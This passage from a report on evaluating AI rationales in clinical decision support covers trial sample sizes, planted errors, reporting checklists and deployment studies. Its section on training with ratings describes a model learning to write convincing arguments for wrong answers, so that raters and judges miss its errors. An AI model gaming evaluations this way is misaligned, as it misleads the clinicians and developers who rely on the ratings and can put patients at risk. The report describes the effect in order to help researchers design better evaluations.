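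The number needed is probably higher, because decisions by the same clinician or about the same case tend to be similar, so each one adds less information. A recent trial in Kenya allowed for this by increasing its sample by half. The same allowance here would mean 3,840 decisions per group. Pairing every case with all three kinds of rationale, and showing each version to different clinicians, would reduce the problem.

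Smaller effects take many more decisions to detect. Detecting a fall in RSR from 65% to 60% would take about 22,500 decisions per group, before any allowance for similarity among decisions.

Measuring RAIR takes far less data than measuring RSR, because CORA's physicians were wrong when the AI was right in 171 decisions. A trial with 720 decisions per group could detect a 15-point change in RAIR, but only about 47 decisions per group would count toward RSR. Researchers could therefore easily show that rationales help clinicians accept good advice without learning whether rationales also make clinicians more likely to follow bad advice.

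### Planting errors

Researchers can shrink the trial by having the AI give wrong advice more often. CORA was wrong in 92 of its 736 decisions, and physicians were initially right in 48 of those. If half of the advice were wrong and physicians were initially right in the same share of those cases, about 26% of decisions would count towards RSR, and the trial would need only 640 decisions per group.

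However, clinicians who notice that an AI is wrong half the time will trust it less. RSR would probably rise and RAIR fall. The effect of rationales might also change, because clinicians who no longer trust the AI may not read its rationales.

Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones, as they seem to have been for EviGen's verifier. Real errors are more likely to occur in difficult cases, which clinicians often get wrong themselves. A model told to defend a wrong answer may also write a different kind of argument from a model that has made a mistake.

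Planting too many errors in the AI's advice can reverse a study's overall result. In the invented results above, good rationales raise RAIR by 15 points and lower RSR by 15 points compared with no rationale. With CORA's mix of cases, that would mean about 35 more right decisions and 10 more wrong ones per 1,000, a net gain of 25. If half the advice were wrong, the same 15-point changes would produce about 20 more right decisions and 39 more wrong ones, a net loss of 19. Researchers who plant errors should therefore recalculate their results for the error rate clinicians will meet in practice.

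A reasonable compromise is to run the AI on thousands of past cases, collect its real mistakes, and have them make up a quarter of the advice in the trial. The trial would then need about 1,280 decisions per group. Researchers could also give some clinicians advice with a lower error rate to see how much the rate matters.

Deliberately wrong advice should never affect a real patient's treatment, so most trials that use it would rely on past or simulated cases. But a study in Nigeria used a design that involves real patients safely. Health workers saw each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it with AI feedback. A physician who had seen neither version of the plan then examined and treated the patient.

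### How training on ratings can break them

Even a well-validated rating may stop working if developers train models to score highly on it. Suppose a model is right 78% of the time, and low ratings flag 65% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, as doctors' reviews did for GPT-4 in the study by Savage and colleagues. An unflagged answer then has an 89% chance of being right.

Now suppose the developer rewards the model for highly rated rationales. The model's answers don't improve, but it learns to write better arguments for all of them, so only 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones get low ratings. An answer without a low rating now has only an 81% chance of being right, barely better than one chosen at random from all the model's answers. The change could still look like progress, because the share of answers with a low rating drops from 28% to 8%.

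This could happen without any intent to deceive. Clinical-R1's training, for example, gave points for good presentation even when the answer was wrong.

Training can exploit a judge's weaknesses too. Schultzberg considers a judge that recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If it recognises only 87% of the good outputs from a new version, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a small decline. The error can also inflate a score. Suppose 35% of a model's rationales are bad both before and after training, but the model has learned to make them look better, so the judge recognises only 85% of the bad ones. The score will rise by 3.5 points although the rationales haven't improved. Testing more cases makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error.

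Developers can reduce the risk by evaluating the model with raters and a rubric that weren't used in training. They should also repeat the error-detection test on the new model's own mistakes. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated on older drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way. A model trained to produce highly rated rationales raises a similar problem, because its ratings go up for a different reason than earlier models' ratings did.

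### What reporting guidelines require

Researchers who publish studies of medical AI can follow several checklists that specify what to report:

- **DECIDE-AI (2022)** is for small, early studies of AI decision support in real clinics. Among other things, it asks how often users agreed with the AI, whether they changed their minds because of it, and what errors occurred.
- **CONSORT-AI (2020)** is for randomised trials. It asks which version of the AI researchers used, how people interacted with it, how its output contributed to decisions, and what any analysis of errors found.
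- **TRIPOD-LLM (2025)** is for studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care. When people have to judge a model's output, it asks about their qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed.

TRIPOD-LLM therefore covers part of the test of agreement between raters. DECIDE-AI comes close to covering RAIR and RSR, but a count of changed minds can mix good changes with bad ones. Readers who saw only that CORA's physicians changed at least 133 of 736 answers would not know that 23 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

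A study could follow all three guidelines without testing whether the system's rationales helped anyone. The guidelines are about honest reporting, not which experiments to run, so this is not really a flaw in them. But a hospital should not take compliance as evidence that a system's rationales are useful.

Older checklists fit language models poorly. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, which cover prediction models, assume a fixed dataset with defined inputs and outputs. A language model's output also depends on the prompt and the surrounding text. Researchers who validate a rating should therefore report the exact prompt and settings, because a new prompt could change the rationales as much as a new model would.

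If a trial used rationale ratings as its main outcome, the *CONSORT-Surrogate* checklist would also apply. Following it would at least make clear to readers that the trial had measured a stand-in.

### What recent deployment studies measured

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models in working clinics. They compared care with and without AI, so they can't isolate the effect of rationales. But some measured both expert ratings and patient outcomes, which gives an idea of how much the two can diverge.

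*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Physicians who reviewed the visits found that clinicians with access to a tool called AI Consult made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The benefit was larger when language models reviewed the visits. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

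*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested a version of the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in the same network. Experts judged that clinicians with AI wrote better notes. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

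Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Researchers will therefore go on using surrogate measures, which makes it more important to know which ones predict patient outcomes.

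The trial also found that clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most urgent alerts and judged 92% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinicians' choices were justified only 28% of the time. The experts rated 42 of the alerts unsafe to some degree, which is too few to reliably measure how often clinicians resisted bad advice.

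*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics, found more harmful advice. The AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but 115 records contained an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. A rating based mainly on agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful recommendations.

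Some trials did not measure health or the quality of decisions as a main outcome. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*) randomly assigned 2,069 patients in China to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 minutes without it, and both specialists and patients gave better ratings when it was used. Shorter visits and better ratings are useful, but they don't show whether the patients got the right treatment.

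The Nigerian study with the independent physicians, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), is the clearest warning about expert ratings. In the study, 21 health workers wrote plans for 660 patients and revised them after feedback from a language model. They changed what they would prescribe for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes, without knowing which plans had used AI, preferred the ones that had.

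The physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. With AI feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and they picked the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

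Abaluck and colleagues explain that a reviewer who reads only the notes can judge whether they are consistent, but can't know what the health worker missed or did not write down. Most people who rate AI rationales are in the same position. To validate their ratings, a study therefore needs to compare them with something that doesn't depend on the same notes, such as a laboratory test or the judgement of a doctor who has examined the patient.
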